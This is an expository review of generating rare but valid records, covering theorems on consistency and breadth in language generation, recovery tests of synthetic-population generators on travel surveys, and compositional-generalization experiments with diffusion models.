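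### Producing only valid records, and all of them

A generator should produce nothing impossible and be able to produce everything possible. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether it can eventually do both. In the paper, a language is a set of valid strings. The generator receives more and more random strings from the true language, which is one of a known, possibly infinite, list of candidates. It achieves consistency if it eventually produces only valid strings it has not yet seen, and breadth if it can eventually produce all such strings.

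A simple example shows the conflict between consistency and breadth. Suppose the valid strings are whole numbers, and the candidate sets are all numbers from −1 up, all numbers from −2 up, and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers, which has no lower limit. Consistency alone is easy, because the generator can keep producing numbers larger than any in its sample. To achieve breadth, it must also determine how far down the valid numbers go.

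If a language of numbers has no floor, a generator that never goes below the lowest number it has seen will always miss infinitely many valid numbers. So at some point it must start treating the language as having no floor, based on a finite sample. But a language with a floor just below that sample's lowest number could have produced the same sample. In that case the generator has started producing invalid numbers, and no later valid example will reveal the error. If it goes back to assuming a floor anyway, the same error can happen again at a lower number.

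Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no generator can achieve both consistency and breadth under three conditions:

- The candidates form a countable list, and a program can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate.
- Valid examples alone are not enough to identify the true language eventually, whichever candidate it is. Most interesting lists of candidates have this property.
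- It is possible to compute whether the generator could ever output a given string. This is true of every program that writes text one token at a time, including large language models.

Consistency alone is possible for any countable list, and the chance of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows. Requiring breadth makes the problem hard. Letting the generator miss a finite number of valid strings does not help if its range of outputs must eventually stop changing. Later papers by Charikar and Pabbaraju and by Kalavasis and colleagues dropped the third condition but used a slightly different condition on the candidates.

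### Why negative examples change the answer

The result reverses if the generator also receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. In the number example, learning that −41 is invalid permanently rules out "no floor".

The method goes back to E. M. Gold's work in 1967. The program goes down its list of candidates and picks the first one that agrees with every labelled example so far. Valid examples eventually rule out any candidate that is too narrow to include them all, but only invalid examples can rule out one that is too broad. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with both kinds of example, a program can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable list of candidates, again with an exponentially falling chance of failure.

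The condition is demanding because every possible string, valid or invalid, must have some chance of appearing with a correct label. In a table, a single rule can label many combinations as impossible. The 73 rules that Manrique-Vallier and Hu used for the Californian census provided more than 52 billion negative examples. An empty cell in a sample is not a negative example, because a combination's absence from the sample doesn't show that it is impossible.

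In practice the labels often come from an imperfect checker. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. They prove that, under four conditions, the loop eventually finds every valid item in a finite domain and nothing else. The loop must keep what it has found, and every undiscovered item must retain enough probability of being generated. The checker must have at least some fixed chance of accepting each valid item, and must never accept an invalid one.

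The last condition matters more as the search goes on. Suppose half of the model's output is invalid, and the checker accepts 90% of valid items and 1% of invalid ones. When 10% of the output is both new and valid, about 5% of the new items the checker accepts are invalid. When only 0.1% is new and valid, that share rises to about 85%, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed.

Retraining can also prevent the loop from ever finding some items, because if each round favours the items already accepted, an undiscovered item's probability can shrink exponentially compared with theirs. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling every new version of the model back towards a fixed starting distribution prevents this, but it does not help with items that the starting distribution excludes. A loop that began with resampled clinic records and never widened its range could run forever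 without generating a patient who both takes the drug and has the condition.

They also warn against applying the Good–Turing estimate to a generator's own output, because there it measures only how rarely the generator repeats itself. A batch of 1,000 distinct but impossible records would have an estimated missing mass of 100%.

The last result assumes that the probability of the jth most likely item falls roughly as 1/j^α, with α above 1, and that the share of output that is valid and the share of valid items that are accepted both stay above some minimum. Finding D different valid items then takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α. If α is 2, finding ten times as many items takes a hundred times as many attempts.

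### Allowing a shrinking share of errors

The impossibility theorem applies when the generator must eventually stop making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows errors to continue forever, provided that their share of the output falls to zero. In its setting, an opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and the generator responds with strings that neither side has produced before.

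Suppose the opponent eventually reveals a share r of the valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei showed that a generator whose errors eventually stop can cover a share of r/2, and that no such generator can guarantee more. Strauss and colleagues add occasional exploration rounds, such as rounds 2, 4, 8 and 16. In these rounds the generator outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, whether or not it is valid. This guarantees coverage of 1 − r or r/3, whichever is larger.

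If the opponent reveals only 10% of the valid strings, Strauss and colleagues' method guarantees 90% coverage, compared with 5% for Kleinberg and Wei's. If it reveals 90%, the guarantees are 30% and 45%. The two methods are equal when it reveals two-thirds. Strauss and colleagues also show that if the generator may repeat revealed strings in even a small fixed share of its output, it can reach full coverage while its error share still falls to zero.

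These guarantees apply only in the limit, and progress towards it can be extremely slow. If exploration happens only at powers of two, just 19 of the first million outputs are exploratory, and the 60th string on the list may not appear until output number 10^18. Exploring more often would be faster but would produce more errors. The equivalent for a table would be to give every cell a tiny probability, including the impossible ones.

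### Finite tables and images

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues does not apply to a table with a fixed number of cells. It requires an infinite set of valid strings, because a growing sample from a finite set eventually contains every string in the set. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if every candidate language is finite, valid examples are enough to identify the true one, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the sample size.

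This is little help with a real survey, because the theorem does not specify how large the sample has to be. A table of twenty yes/no attributes has about a million cells. Even in the most favourable case, where all of them are possible and equally common, it would take about 15 million records on average for every cell to appear. The argument about the two cities works at any sample size and does not require an infinite set, so it is the more relevant limit for a table.

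Consistency and breadth also depend only on whether a combination's probability is above zero, not on how large it is. A latent class model that gives every cell some probability therefore has perfect breadth, even if it would produce a particular real combination only once in a trillion records. But it fails on consistency, because it gives some probability to impossible combinations such as a toddler with a driving licence, even if it would almost never produce one.

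The number of possible digital images of a fixed size is also finite, but a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10^2,466 possible versions. No sample will ever cover all the valid ones. Validity is also less clear-cut for images than the theorems require. A picture of a rare road accident with one slightly wrong shadow may be usable for some purposes and useless for others.

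An impossibility theorem of this kind shows that every generator fails on some population, but that population may be very contrived, and real populations may be much easier. Researchers can only find out how many impossible records a method produces for each real combination it recovers by testing it on a population whose members they already know.

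## Recovery tests against a known population

Researchers have no complete file of a city's residents to test a generator against, so they treat a large survey as the population. They draw a small random sample from it, fit the generator only to that sample, and usually generate as many records as the full survey contains. Then they count how many of the combinations found in the survey but missing from the sample appear in the generated records.

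Most of these tests come from transport planning. To predict traffic, planners simulate every resident's day, which takes millions of synthetic people. Their surveys usually cover only 1% to 5% of real residents. In *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Lim, Yun and colleagues give elderly people who live alone in the countryside as an example of a group that such a survey can miss.

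### How the scores work

Let r(c) be the number of people in the reference survey with combination c, and g(c) the number of generated records with it. A combination is missing if it occurs in the reference but not in the training sample. Abbasi and colleagues define these scores:

- Feasibility is Σ g(c) over all combinations that occur in the reference, divided by the total number of generated records.
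- Novelty is the share of missing combinations that the generator produces at least once.
- Count-weighted novelty is Σ min(r(c), g(c)) / Σ r(c), with both sums taken over the missing combinations.

They also calculate diversity and weighted diversity, which apply the last two formulas to every combination in the reference.

Suppose three combinations are missing from the training sample, and 10, 4 and 1 people in the reference have them. The generator produces the first 3 times, the second 9 times and the third never. Its novelty is 2/3, or 67%, because it produces two of the three missing combinations. Its weighted score is 7/15, or 47%. It gets credit for 3, 4 and 0 people, since the five surplus records of the second combination don't count.

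The weighted score is stricter, but it is a poor guide to the rarest cases. Missing the combination that only one person has lowers the generator's score by just 1/15 of the total. Producing that combination 500 times would add the same amount to the score as producing it once.

Older studies measure recall, the share of people in the reference whose combination appears anywhere in the generated data. Recall includes people whose combination was already in the training sample, so a program that only copies its sample can still score well. These studies call feasibility "precision".

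### The first test, on Danish trips

Garrido and colleagues proposed the test in 2019. They trained their models on 30,349 respondents to the Danish national travel survey and used 14,054 others as the reference. The smallest table paired the municipality where a trip began with the one where it ended, which gave 99 × 99 = 9,801 cells. The reference contained 325 pairs that the training respondents had not reported.

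Two crude methods recovered all 325. One picked every value at random, and the other drew each column separately at its real frequencies. The two neural networks, a VAE and a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN, which has a training rule that reduces mode dropping), missed some.

The random method succeeded because it spread 200,000 records over 9,801 cells, which left hardly any cell empty. For each pair it recovered, it also produced about 25 pairs that neither group of respondents had reported, compared with about 20 for the WGAN. In a table this small, the WGAN was therefore only slightly more selective than a program with no information about Denmark.

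In large tables, the networks did much better than drawing each column separately or using the random method. Adding job sector, education, income, age and gender raised the number of cells to about 830 million. For each combination recovered, the WGAN produced about 140 unattested ones, the VAE about 200, and drawing each column separately more than 3,000. The random method's ratio was about 1,700 times the WGAN's.

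Garrido and colleagues count every combination absent from their data as a structural zero, meaning an impossible combination. For the smallest table this is clearly wrong, since a Dane can travel between any two municipalities. Nearly all of the pairs counted as impossible were trips that none of about 44,000 respondents happened to report. Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, also object that Garrido and colleagues' training and test sets are too similar to represent the gap between a small survey and a whole population.

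### A million Korean travellers

Kim and Bansal therefore built a much larger reference by pooling three South Korean household travel surveys, from 2010, 2016 and 2021, into a file of 1,066,319 people with 13 attributes. The attributes allow about 197 million combinations, of which 264,005 occur in the file. A 5% sample contained 30,837 of these, and 56.4% of the people in the file had a combination found in the sample. A program that copies the sample would thus have a feasibility of 100% and a recall of 56.4%.

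To improve on this, Kim and Bansal started from a guess about what distinguishes the two kinds of empty cell. They reasoned that a real combination missing from the sample should resemble the sampled people more closely than an impossible one does. During training, their program finds the nearest sampled person to each generated record and adds a penalty proportional to the average of these distances:

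R = (1/M) × Σⱼ minᵢ distance(generated record j, sampled person i)

M is the number of generated records in the batch. In the simpler version, the distance depends on how many attributes differ. A second term has the opposite purpose, rewarding the network for generating records that are far, on average, from all the sampled people. This pushes it to generate unusual people it would otherwise leave out.

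The penalty raised the WGAN's feasibility from 79.7% to 89.0%, but its recall fell from 80.2% to 74.7%, and the number of distinct combinations it produced fell from 279,336 to 155,586. The reward for unusual people raised both scores by about one percentage point or less. Combining the penalty and the reward did not give the best overall score for either type of network.

Distance from the sample is only a crude guide to whether a combination is possible. A toddler with a driving licence differs from a real toddler in just one attribute, as does the clinic's patient on both A and B from a real patient on A. Kim and Bansal found that the missing combinations their networks recovered tended to lie closer to the sample than the unattested ones, but they acknowledge exceptions in both directions. They also note that moving from the 55–60 age group to the 60–65 group can matter more than other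 steps in age, because people retire. They therefore tried a second measure of distance, taken from a network that had learned which attribute values go together by filling in blanks. With this measure the penalty had a milder effect, and the WGAN reached a feasibility of 84.6% and a recall of 77.7%.

In *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025), Tang, Lu and Feng ran the same test with a diffusion model and without such a penalty. The model reached a recall of 83.8% and a feasibility of 81.1%. The combinations in their 5% sample covered 56.35% of people, so the model must have covered at least 63% of the people whose combinations were missing from the sample.

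Tang and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model beats the GANs and VAEs, but they copied the GAN and VAE scores from Kim and Bansal instead of running those models, because they found the earlier work hard to replicate. The diffusion model's lead is also small. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and feasibility, was 82.4%, compared with 81.2% for Kim and Bansal's best WGAN. Lim and colleagues' WGAN scored 81.1% on the same surveys, while Kim and Bansal's plain WGAN had scored 79.9%, so two teams' versions of the same type of network can differ by as much as the diffusion model's lead.

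### Pairing a language model with a Bayesian network

Lim and colleagues used a language model because its training text contains information that a 5% sample lacks. A model trained on a lot of text about children and cars might give a low probability to a six-year-old car owner, even without an explicit rule against it.

They trained a distilled version of GPT-2, a small model with about 82 million parameters, on the sample, with each person written as a series of short sentences, one for each attribute. A Bayesian network fitted to the sample determined the order of the sentences, so that the model would generate each value after the attribute it most depends on. For example, education came before age, and age before driving licence. For comparison, they trained another copy with the sentences in random order and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a few example records without further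 training.

| Method | Study | Distinct combinations | Recall | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the sample | Kim and Bansal | 30,837 | 56.4% | 100% |
| Bayesian network | Kim and Bansal | 303,723 | 78.4% | 73.7% |
| Plain VAE | Kim and Bansal | 355,277 | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| Plain WGAN | Kim and Bansal | 279,336 | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| WGAN with distance penalty | Kim and Bansal | 155,586 | 74.7% | 89.0% |
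| Diffusion model | Tang and colleagues | 288,862 | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o with examples | Lim and colleagues | 40,666 | 50.2% | 84.6% |
| GPT-2, random order | Lim and colleagues | 180,504 | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-2, Bayesian network order | Lim and colleagues | 120,541 | 76.0% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o covered fewer people than copying the sample would have. Most of the improvement in the two GPT-2 versions came from fine-tuning on the sample. Compared with a random order, the Bayesian network's order raised feasibility by 4.5 points but lowered recall by 4.3, and its F1 score was slightly lower (84.6% against 85.2%). Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better. Longer training made the output more feasible and less varied. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, had the opposite effect.

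Apart from copying, GPT-2 with the Bayesian network's order is the most feasible method in the table, but it is a poor choice for finding rare cases. It produced 120,541 combinations, while the reference contains 264,005, so it must have missed more than half of them. Its recall still reached 76% because it produced the common ones. At the other extreme, the plain VAE produced 355,277 combinations, so at least 91,000 of them must be absent from the reference.

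GPT-2 also reproduced frequencies much less accurately than Lim and colleagues' WGAN. Its error was nearly eight times as large for the shares of single attributes, such as the proportion of people in each age group, and about six times as large for pairs of attributes. Planners can correct some errors of this kind afterwards. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network and a diffusion model to generate a pool of people much larger than the population needed, from which a later step selects. But that step can only match published totals, which seldom exist for rare combinations.

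A planner may also find it hard to match the scores in the table. Kim and Bansal chose their models' settings by F1 score, calculated from the full reference population, and so did Lim and colleagues. A planner with only a 5% sample can't calculate that score. The best they can do is run the whole test within their own survey and hope the settings carry over. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using default settings.

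A second dataset can also supply outside information. *Enhancing Diversity and Feasibility* (2026) trains a single GAN on both census and travel-survey data so that each dataset can fill gaps in the other.

### What the Montreal scores hide

Abbasi and colleagues used the 2018 Montreal travel survey as their reference, with 162,588 people and seven attributes. They trained four WGANs on a 1% sample, which contained 628 of the survey's 4,282 attribute combinations. About 22% of the people in the survey had one of the 3,654 combinations missing from the sample.

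One network was a plain WGAN. The other three each added a training term that discourages the network from turning different random inputs into similar people. CLAP penalizes similar outputs from two unrelated inputs. LDR rewards the network if a small change to the input makes a large difference to the output. IGP compares the distance between two outputs with the distance between their inputs. None of these terms uses information about which people are possible.

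| Network | Feasibility | Novelty | Weighted novelty | Distinct new combinations that are attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain WGAN | 89.8% | 60.0% | 47.9% | 38% |
| CLAP | 93.5% | 63.7% | 54.8% | 48% |
| LDR | 93.4% | 67.6% | 54.5% | 51% |
| IGP | 91.9% | 70.6% | 57.9% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the scores that Abbasi and colleagues report. CLAP, for example, produced 5,412 distinct combinations. Its diversity of 67.8% means that 2,903 of them occur in the survey, and its novelty of 63.7% means that 2,328 of those were missing from the sample. The other 575 or so were in the sample, which leaves about 4,837 new combinations. Of these, 2,328 (48%) occur in the survey and the rest match nobody in it, although CLAP's feasibility is 93.5%.

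Feasibility is much higher because it is calculated over records, not distinct combinations. CLAP produced each attested combination about 52 times on average and each unattested one about 4 times, so its 2,509 unattested combinations make up only 6.5% of its records. Even among the records with a new combination, no more than about 35% are unattested, because the network produces the more common missing combinations many times.

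The relevant figure depends on the use. If a planner simulates everyone in the file, about one synthetic resident in 15 is unattested. A tester who wants a list of new cases would remove duplicates and everything already in the sample, leaving a list in which more than half of the cases are unattested.

Some of the unattested combinations are easy to rule out. The survey has a code for "children under 4 years" in both the employment and mobility columns, and each code covers 3.63% of people, exactly the same share as the youngest age group. If the three always go together, nearly half of the table's 27,720 cells are contradictions, such as a 40-year-old whose employment status is "child under 4". A program that applied only this rule and picked at random from the remaining empty cells would hit an attested combination about 26% of the time. The four networks did so between 38% and 51% of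 the time, which is better than chance by less than a factor of two.

The four networks reproduced frequencies less accurately for combinations missing from the sample than for those in it. Their weighted scores were between 71% and 73% for combinations in the sample and between 48% and 58% for missing ones. The extra training terms therefore improved the frequencies of missing combinations but made little difference to the rest.

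Longer combinations were also harder to recover. In a second stage, Abbasi and colleagues generated each person's trips for the day and checked sequences of trip purposes, such as work, then shopping, then home. The models recovered between 87% and 96% of the pairs of consecutive purposes that the sample lacked, but only 30% to 44% of the triples.

### When the answer key is incomplete

The reference in all of these tests is itself a survey, so even a generator that drew from the true population would score below 100% on feasibility.

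The Good–Turing estimate gives an idea of how far below 100% a perfect generator's feasibility could fall. In Montreal, at most 4,282 combinations can belong to exactly one person, which is 2.6% of 162,588. If the respondents were independent draws, a perfect generator should therefore have a feasibility of about 97% or more. The four networks scored between 90% and 94%, so gaps in the survey explain less than half of their unattested records. The rest are either impossible combinations or rare ones that the networks produced too often.

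Gaps in the survey could explain a larger part of the distinct combinations. By the same estimate, a second real survey of Montreal would include about one person with an unattested combination for each combination that the first recorded only once. If the first recorded a third of its 4,282 combinations only once, the second would include about 1,400 such people. The networks produced between 2,400 and 3,600 unattested combinations, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as impossible.

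In the Korean data the gaps are probably much larger. Lim and colleagues assume that their million records lack very few real combinations, but Tang and colleagues expect the gap between the surveys and the nation to be similar to the gap between the 5% sample and the surveys, given a similar sampling rate. If so, about 44% of Koreans would have a combination the surveys lack. That figure is too high, because the share of people with missing combinations depends on the number of records, and a million records leave out much less than 50,000 do.

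A rough estimate lies between the two. The combinations missing from the 5% sample belong to an average of about two people each in the full file. If half of them belong to one person, the Good–Turing estimate is about 11%, and a perfect generator would have a feasibility of about 89%. The plain WGAN's 80% would then be only about nine points lower. GPT-2's 95% would be higher than a perfect generator's score, which is possible only if a generator favours common combinations over rare ones.

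The reference also leaves out anyone the survey could not reach. A household travel survey does not include people who have no household, and a generator that produced them would be penalized. The test has a similar limit because the training sample is drawn at random. It lacks a combination only by chance, and usually still includes people much like those who have it. If doctors avoid prescribing drug A to patients with condition B, a clinic's records will lack that combination because of the doctors' decisions. A high novelty score in Montreal is weak evidence that a generator would represent those patients accurately.

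## Training experiments that withhold chosen combinations

In the survey tests, the training sample lacks some combinations by chance. Some researchers instead choose which combinations to withhold. They might train an image generator on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then request a blue triangle.

Researchers who draw their training images with a program can leave out a combination, such as a blue triangle, and know that no training image shows it. Nobody outside the company can check whether a combination is missing from the training images of most commercial generators. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) gives the example of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks. Text-to-image models draw this convincingly, but their training images may have included it.

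The same program can also draw blue triangles, so the researchers know that the withheld combination is possible and have a correct picture to compare with the output. An unattested Montrealer, by contrast, may or may not be a real person whom the survey missed. The training data includes both blue objects and triangles, so if the generator can draw each but not a blue triangle, the new pairing must be the problem. The researchers can then change one thing, such as the number of withheld combinations, and train again.

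Most of these experiments use diffusion models.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

To train a diffusion model, a program gradually fades each training image while adding random noise, until only noise is left. A neural network learns to reverse this by estimating the score at every noise level. The score is the direction in which to change each pixel to make the noisy image more probable. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and changes the pixels in the direction of the score as the noise level falls.

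For a finite training set, the correct score has an exact formula. If x is the noisy image, yᵢ is training image i, and a is the fading factor (1 for the original image and 0 for pure noise), then

score(x) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) × (a·yᵢ − x) / (1 − a²)

Wᵢ(x) is the probability that the noisy image x started out as training image i. Each training image pulls x towards itself, and the pull is stronger when this probability is higher.

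If image 7 has a slightly higher weight than the others, x moves towards it, which raises its weight and draws x closer still. Soon image 7 has nearly all the weight, and the program produces an exact copy of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that a network which learned the score perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Anything in a diffusion model's output that the source sample lacks therefore comes from an imperfect fit.

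### New images from small patches

Kamb and Ganguli traced the imperfection to the design of the network. A convolutional network, a common type for images, calculates the change to each pixel from a small window around it. Their formula for the best score that such a network can achieve is nearly the same, except that each pixel has its own weights, calculated from its own window. A pixel in one corner can therefore end up matching image 7 while a pixel in the opposite corner matches image 12. Convolutional networks also apply the same calculation everywhere, so a patch from the left of a training image can appear on the right of a new one.

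Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the output can be any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. An image that is black on the left and white on the right qualifies, because a pixel on the border has the same colour as six of the nine pixels in its window, counting itself. An image with a single white pixel on a black background doesn't qualify, because the other eight pixels in that pixel's window are black. The number of new images that can come from the two training images grows exponentially with the size of the image.

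The theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli set their formula's window size to match a trained network's, then gave both the same starting noise. On four sets of small images, the median r² between the two outputs was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. Many current models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such model, the median was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies.

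The networks also made impossible images, as the theory predicted. When trained on pictures of clothes, they produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the last stages of generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or a gap without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. The resulting images are structural zeros, even though each patch looks right.

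Using a small window treats distant parts of an image as unrelated once their surroundings are known, much as sampling the clinic's columns separately treats A and B as unrelated.

### Four training combinations out of eight

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran an early experiment of this kind with diffusion models. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Each image came with a three-digit code for its combination, and the researchers tested the model with the four codes missing from the training data.

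The model learned the training combinations first. After about 20 passes through the data, it could also draw the three withheld combinations that differ from a training combination in one attribute. The small blue triangle differs from all four training combinations in at least two attributes. The model quite suddenly began to draw it only after about 40 passes.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the jump to the way probabilities multiply, since an image is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each attribute right, independently of the others, it gets all three right 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, that rises to 73%. Steady progress on the separate attributes therefore looks like a sudden ability to combine them. Anyone who stopped training after 30 passes would have concluded that the model could not draw small blue triangles.

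Longer training can also make a model's outputs more like its source sample. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two models trained on separate sets of celebrity photographs. The two models' outputs became less alike, and each model's outputs became more like its own training images, before either model's error on new images began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting.

The choice of training combinations also mattered. In another run, the model again trained on four combinations that included every attribute value at least once, but one value appeared only in pictures of a small triangle, so no example separated that value from the shape. When the researchers requested circles with that value, the model drew small triangles. Further training on one of the missing combinations did not fix this. Depending on the combination, the model either kept drawing small triangles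 or lost what it had learned before.

### More combinations help, but more images of each do not

A larger study, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), varied six attributes: size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape. For each pair of attributes, the researchers listed their combinations in a grid and trained a model on a share of them, which they call the coverage. Every value appeared in training at least once. They then tested four kinds of request: combinations from training, withheld combinations of trained values, requests with one value outside its trained range, and requests with both values outside.

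The grid for colour and count paired eight colours with one, two or three objects, giving 24 combinations. The table shows how often the models got an attribute right in withheld combinations of trained values, averaged over six training runs. The models scored more than 99% throughout on the combinations they had trained on.

| Pair | Attribute scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
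|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Colour and count | Colour | 79.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6% | 83.7% | 46.4% |

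Some of these averages come from runs with very different results. The 38.2% average for count at the lowest coverage has a standard deviation of 42 points, so some runs must have done very well and others very badly with the same training images.

Shape and count is the only pair that failed at every coverage level. At 75% coverage, 79% of the images contained objects that touched and merged into a blob, although the model kept objects apart in the combinations it had trained on. The grid has only 12 combinations, and every value had to appear in training, so "25%" coverage meant six combinations and "50%" meant seven. The test therefore provides little evidence of how coverage affects this pair.

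Accuracy on size and shape improved with coverage, but size accuracy did not reach 90%. Sethi and colleagues suggest this is because the two attributes interact. Their program defines size by a radius, and a triangle with a radius of 12 pixels covers a different area from a circle with the same radius. Two-thirds of the size errors at the highest coverage were triangles of this radius, which the models drew about 8% too large. Most real attributes interact much more than size and shape do here.

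In these tests, higher coverage also meant more images and longer training, since each combination had the same number of images. Sethi and colleagues therefore ran another test that fixed the total at about 15,000 images. It used four shapes and eight colours, which gave 32 combinations. Accuracy on the withheld combinations was 38% after training on 8 combinations, 90% after training on 16 and 100% after training on 24, even though the number of images per combination fell from 1,875 to 625. Using more images per combination at the same coverage brought no consistent gain.

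They then varied the number of shapes and colours, with about the same total number of images. What seemed to matter was how many colours the model had seen with each shape, on average:

- With two colours per shape, the two set-ups scored 38% and 42%.
- With four, the scores were 59%, 90%, 100% and 100%.
- With six or more, all six set-ups scored 100%.

Coverage alone predicts the scores less well than the number of training combinations per shape. The set-ups with 25% coverage scored anywhere from 38% to 100%, and the one that scored 100% had the most shapes and colours. But the total number of training combinations explains the results about as well as the number per shape, since every set-up with at least 24 combinations also scored 100%. Twelve set-ups are too few to separate the two explanations.

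Under either explanation, adding a few records of each of many different combinations to the source sample would probably help a generator more than adding a thousand records of common ones.

### Values outside the trained range

The same kind of model did much worse at extrapolation. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Accuracy was 96.8% for sizes between these, such as 12.5 pixels, and 51.5% for sizes outside the range (1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels). Always drawing the nearest trained size would have scored 7.1%, so the models did extrapolate a little. All three training runs succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above.

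The limit depended on the range of radii in the training data. A model trained on radii of 11 to 26 pixels succeeded up to at least 32, while one trained on 9 to 16 succeeded only up to 18. Using eight times as many images within the same range didn't help, and neither did a network about 14 times as large.

In the rotation test, accuracy within the range of trained angles did not predict accuracy outside it. Ten runs that differed only in their random starting points were all accurate to within about half a degree on trained angles and the angles between them. Outside that range, four runs had an average error below 2 degrees, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees, and three by more than 40.

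An out-of-range value could also spoil attributes that stayed in range. This table gives the results for one model trained on four attributes at once:

| Request | Size right | Position right | Shape right | Colour right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld combination, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

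When the researchers requested a position outside the trained area, 65% of the images contained a malformed object that matched no shape. In a model trained only on position and size, an out-of-range position lowered the accuracy of in-range sizes from 99.7% to 8.9%. Size did not affect position in the same way. A tester who pushes one attribute beyond its recorded range should also check the other columns, because the errors may be there.

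### How the form of the request changes the result

Bradley trained diffusion models on scenes with one to three objects, then asked for scenes with more. A model could draw up to seven objects when it received their positions as marked squares on a grid, but no more than three when it received the same positions as a list. The training images were the same in both cases, so the images alone did not determine which new scenes a model could produce.

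Whether this counts as extrapolation also depends on how the file's columns describe a scene. A scene with seven objects is out of range if one column gives the number of objects, but if there is a yes/no column for each square of the grid, the same scene recombines values that all appear in training.

To explain the difference, Bradley starts from a case in which requests combine perfectly. Suppose that each request j controls its own patch of pixels and that the patches don't overlap. The probability of an image is then a product:

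p(image | all requests) = p(remaining pixels | no request) × p(patch 1 | request 1) × p(patch 2 | request 2) × …

The score is the slope of the logarithm of this probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and for a pixel in patch 1, only the term for patch 1 contributes to the slope. That pixel's score therefore depends only on the other pixels in patch 1 and on request 1. Bradley also proves that if every pixel's score depends only on its own patch and that patch's request, the probability must be a product of this form.

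The trained models matched the theory. In the model that could draw seven objects, each pixel responded mainly to nearby pixels and nearby requests. In the two that failed, pixels also responded to requests for distant parts of the scene. Bradley then rebuilt the failing models so that distant requests could not affect a pixel. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could draw at least some of the time.

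| Form of the request | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| List of every object's position | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Position of one object only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position of one object only, distant requests blocked | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List, distant requests blocked | Not tested | 9 | Not tested |

When distant requests were blocked, a model trained only on single-object scenes could draw scenes with five objects. Its training data gave no evidence that such scenes exist. The designer supplied that possibility by building in the assumption that objects don't affect each other. The assumption is true of these scenes as long as the objects are far enough apart, but it would be wrong for a cat eating sushi.

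Bradley found that in SDXL, a text-to-image model, each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, but different pixels did not depend on separate parts of the prompt. This is unsurprising, since a word such as "watercolour" affects the whole picture. Bradley found some evidence of separation in the network's internal features, where style and content may combine even though they affect the same pixels.

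Sethi and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how a circle's size was specified. When they replaced the number with a sentence stating it, accuracy on sizes between the trained ones fell from 96.8% to 13.3% in a single run. A model given numbers can learn that 12.5 lies between 12 and 13, but the text encoder apparently did not preserve that order well enough.

### Adding separately learned concepts

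Instead of relying on one model to combine requests, a programmer can train a model for each concept and add their scores during generation. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, examine when this gives the right result. Suppose that model 0 has learned empty backgrounds, model 1 scenes with a single object at the lower left, and model 2 scenes with a single object at the upper right. The combined score is

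s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₀)

Each bracket is the difference that one object makes to an empty scene. At the upper right, model 1's scenes are as empty as the background, so the first bracket is zero there and does not affect the second object. The result is a scene with both objects, which none of the three models could produce by itself.

Bradley and colleagues prove that this works when each concept controls its own set of pixels and the sets do not overlap. In each concept's images, the pixels outside its set must also look like the background and be independent of the pixels inside it. Real scenes meet these conditions only approximately. In the experiments, the method succeeded for several objects but got worse as the number of objects grew.

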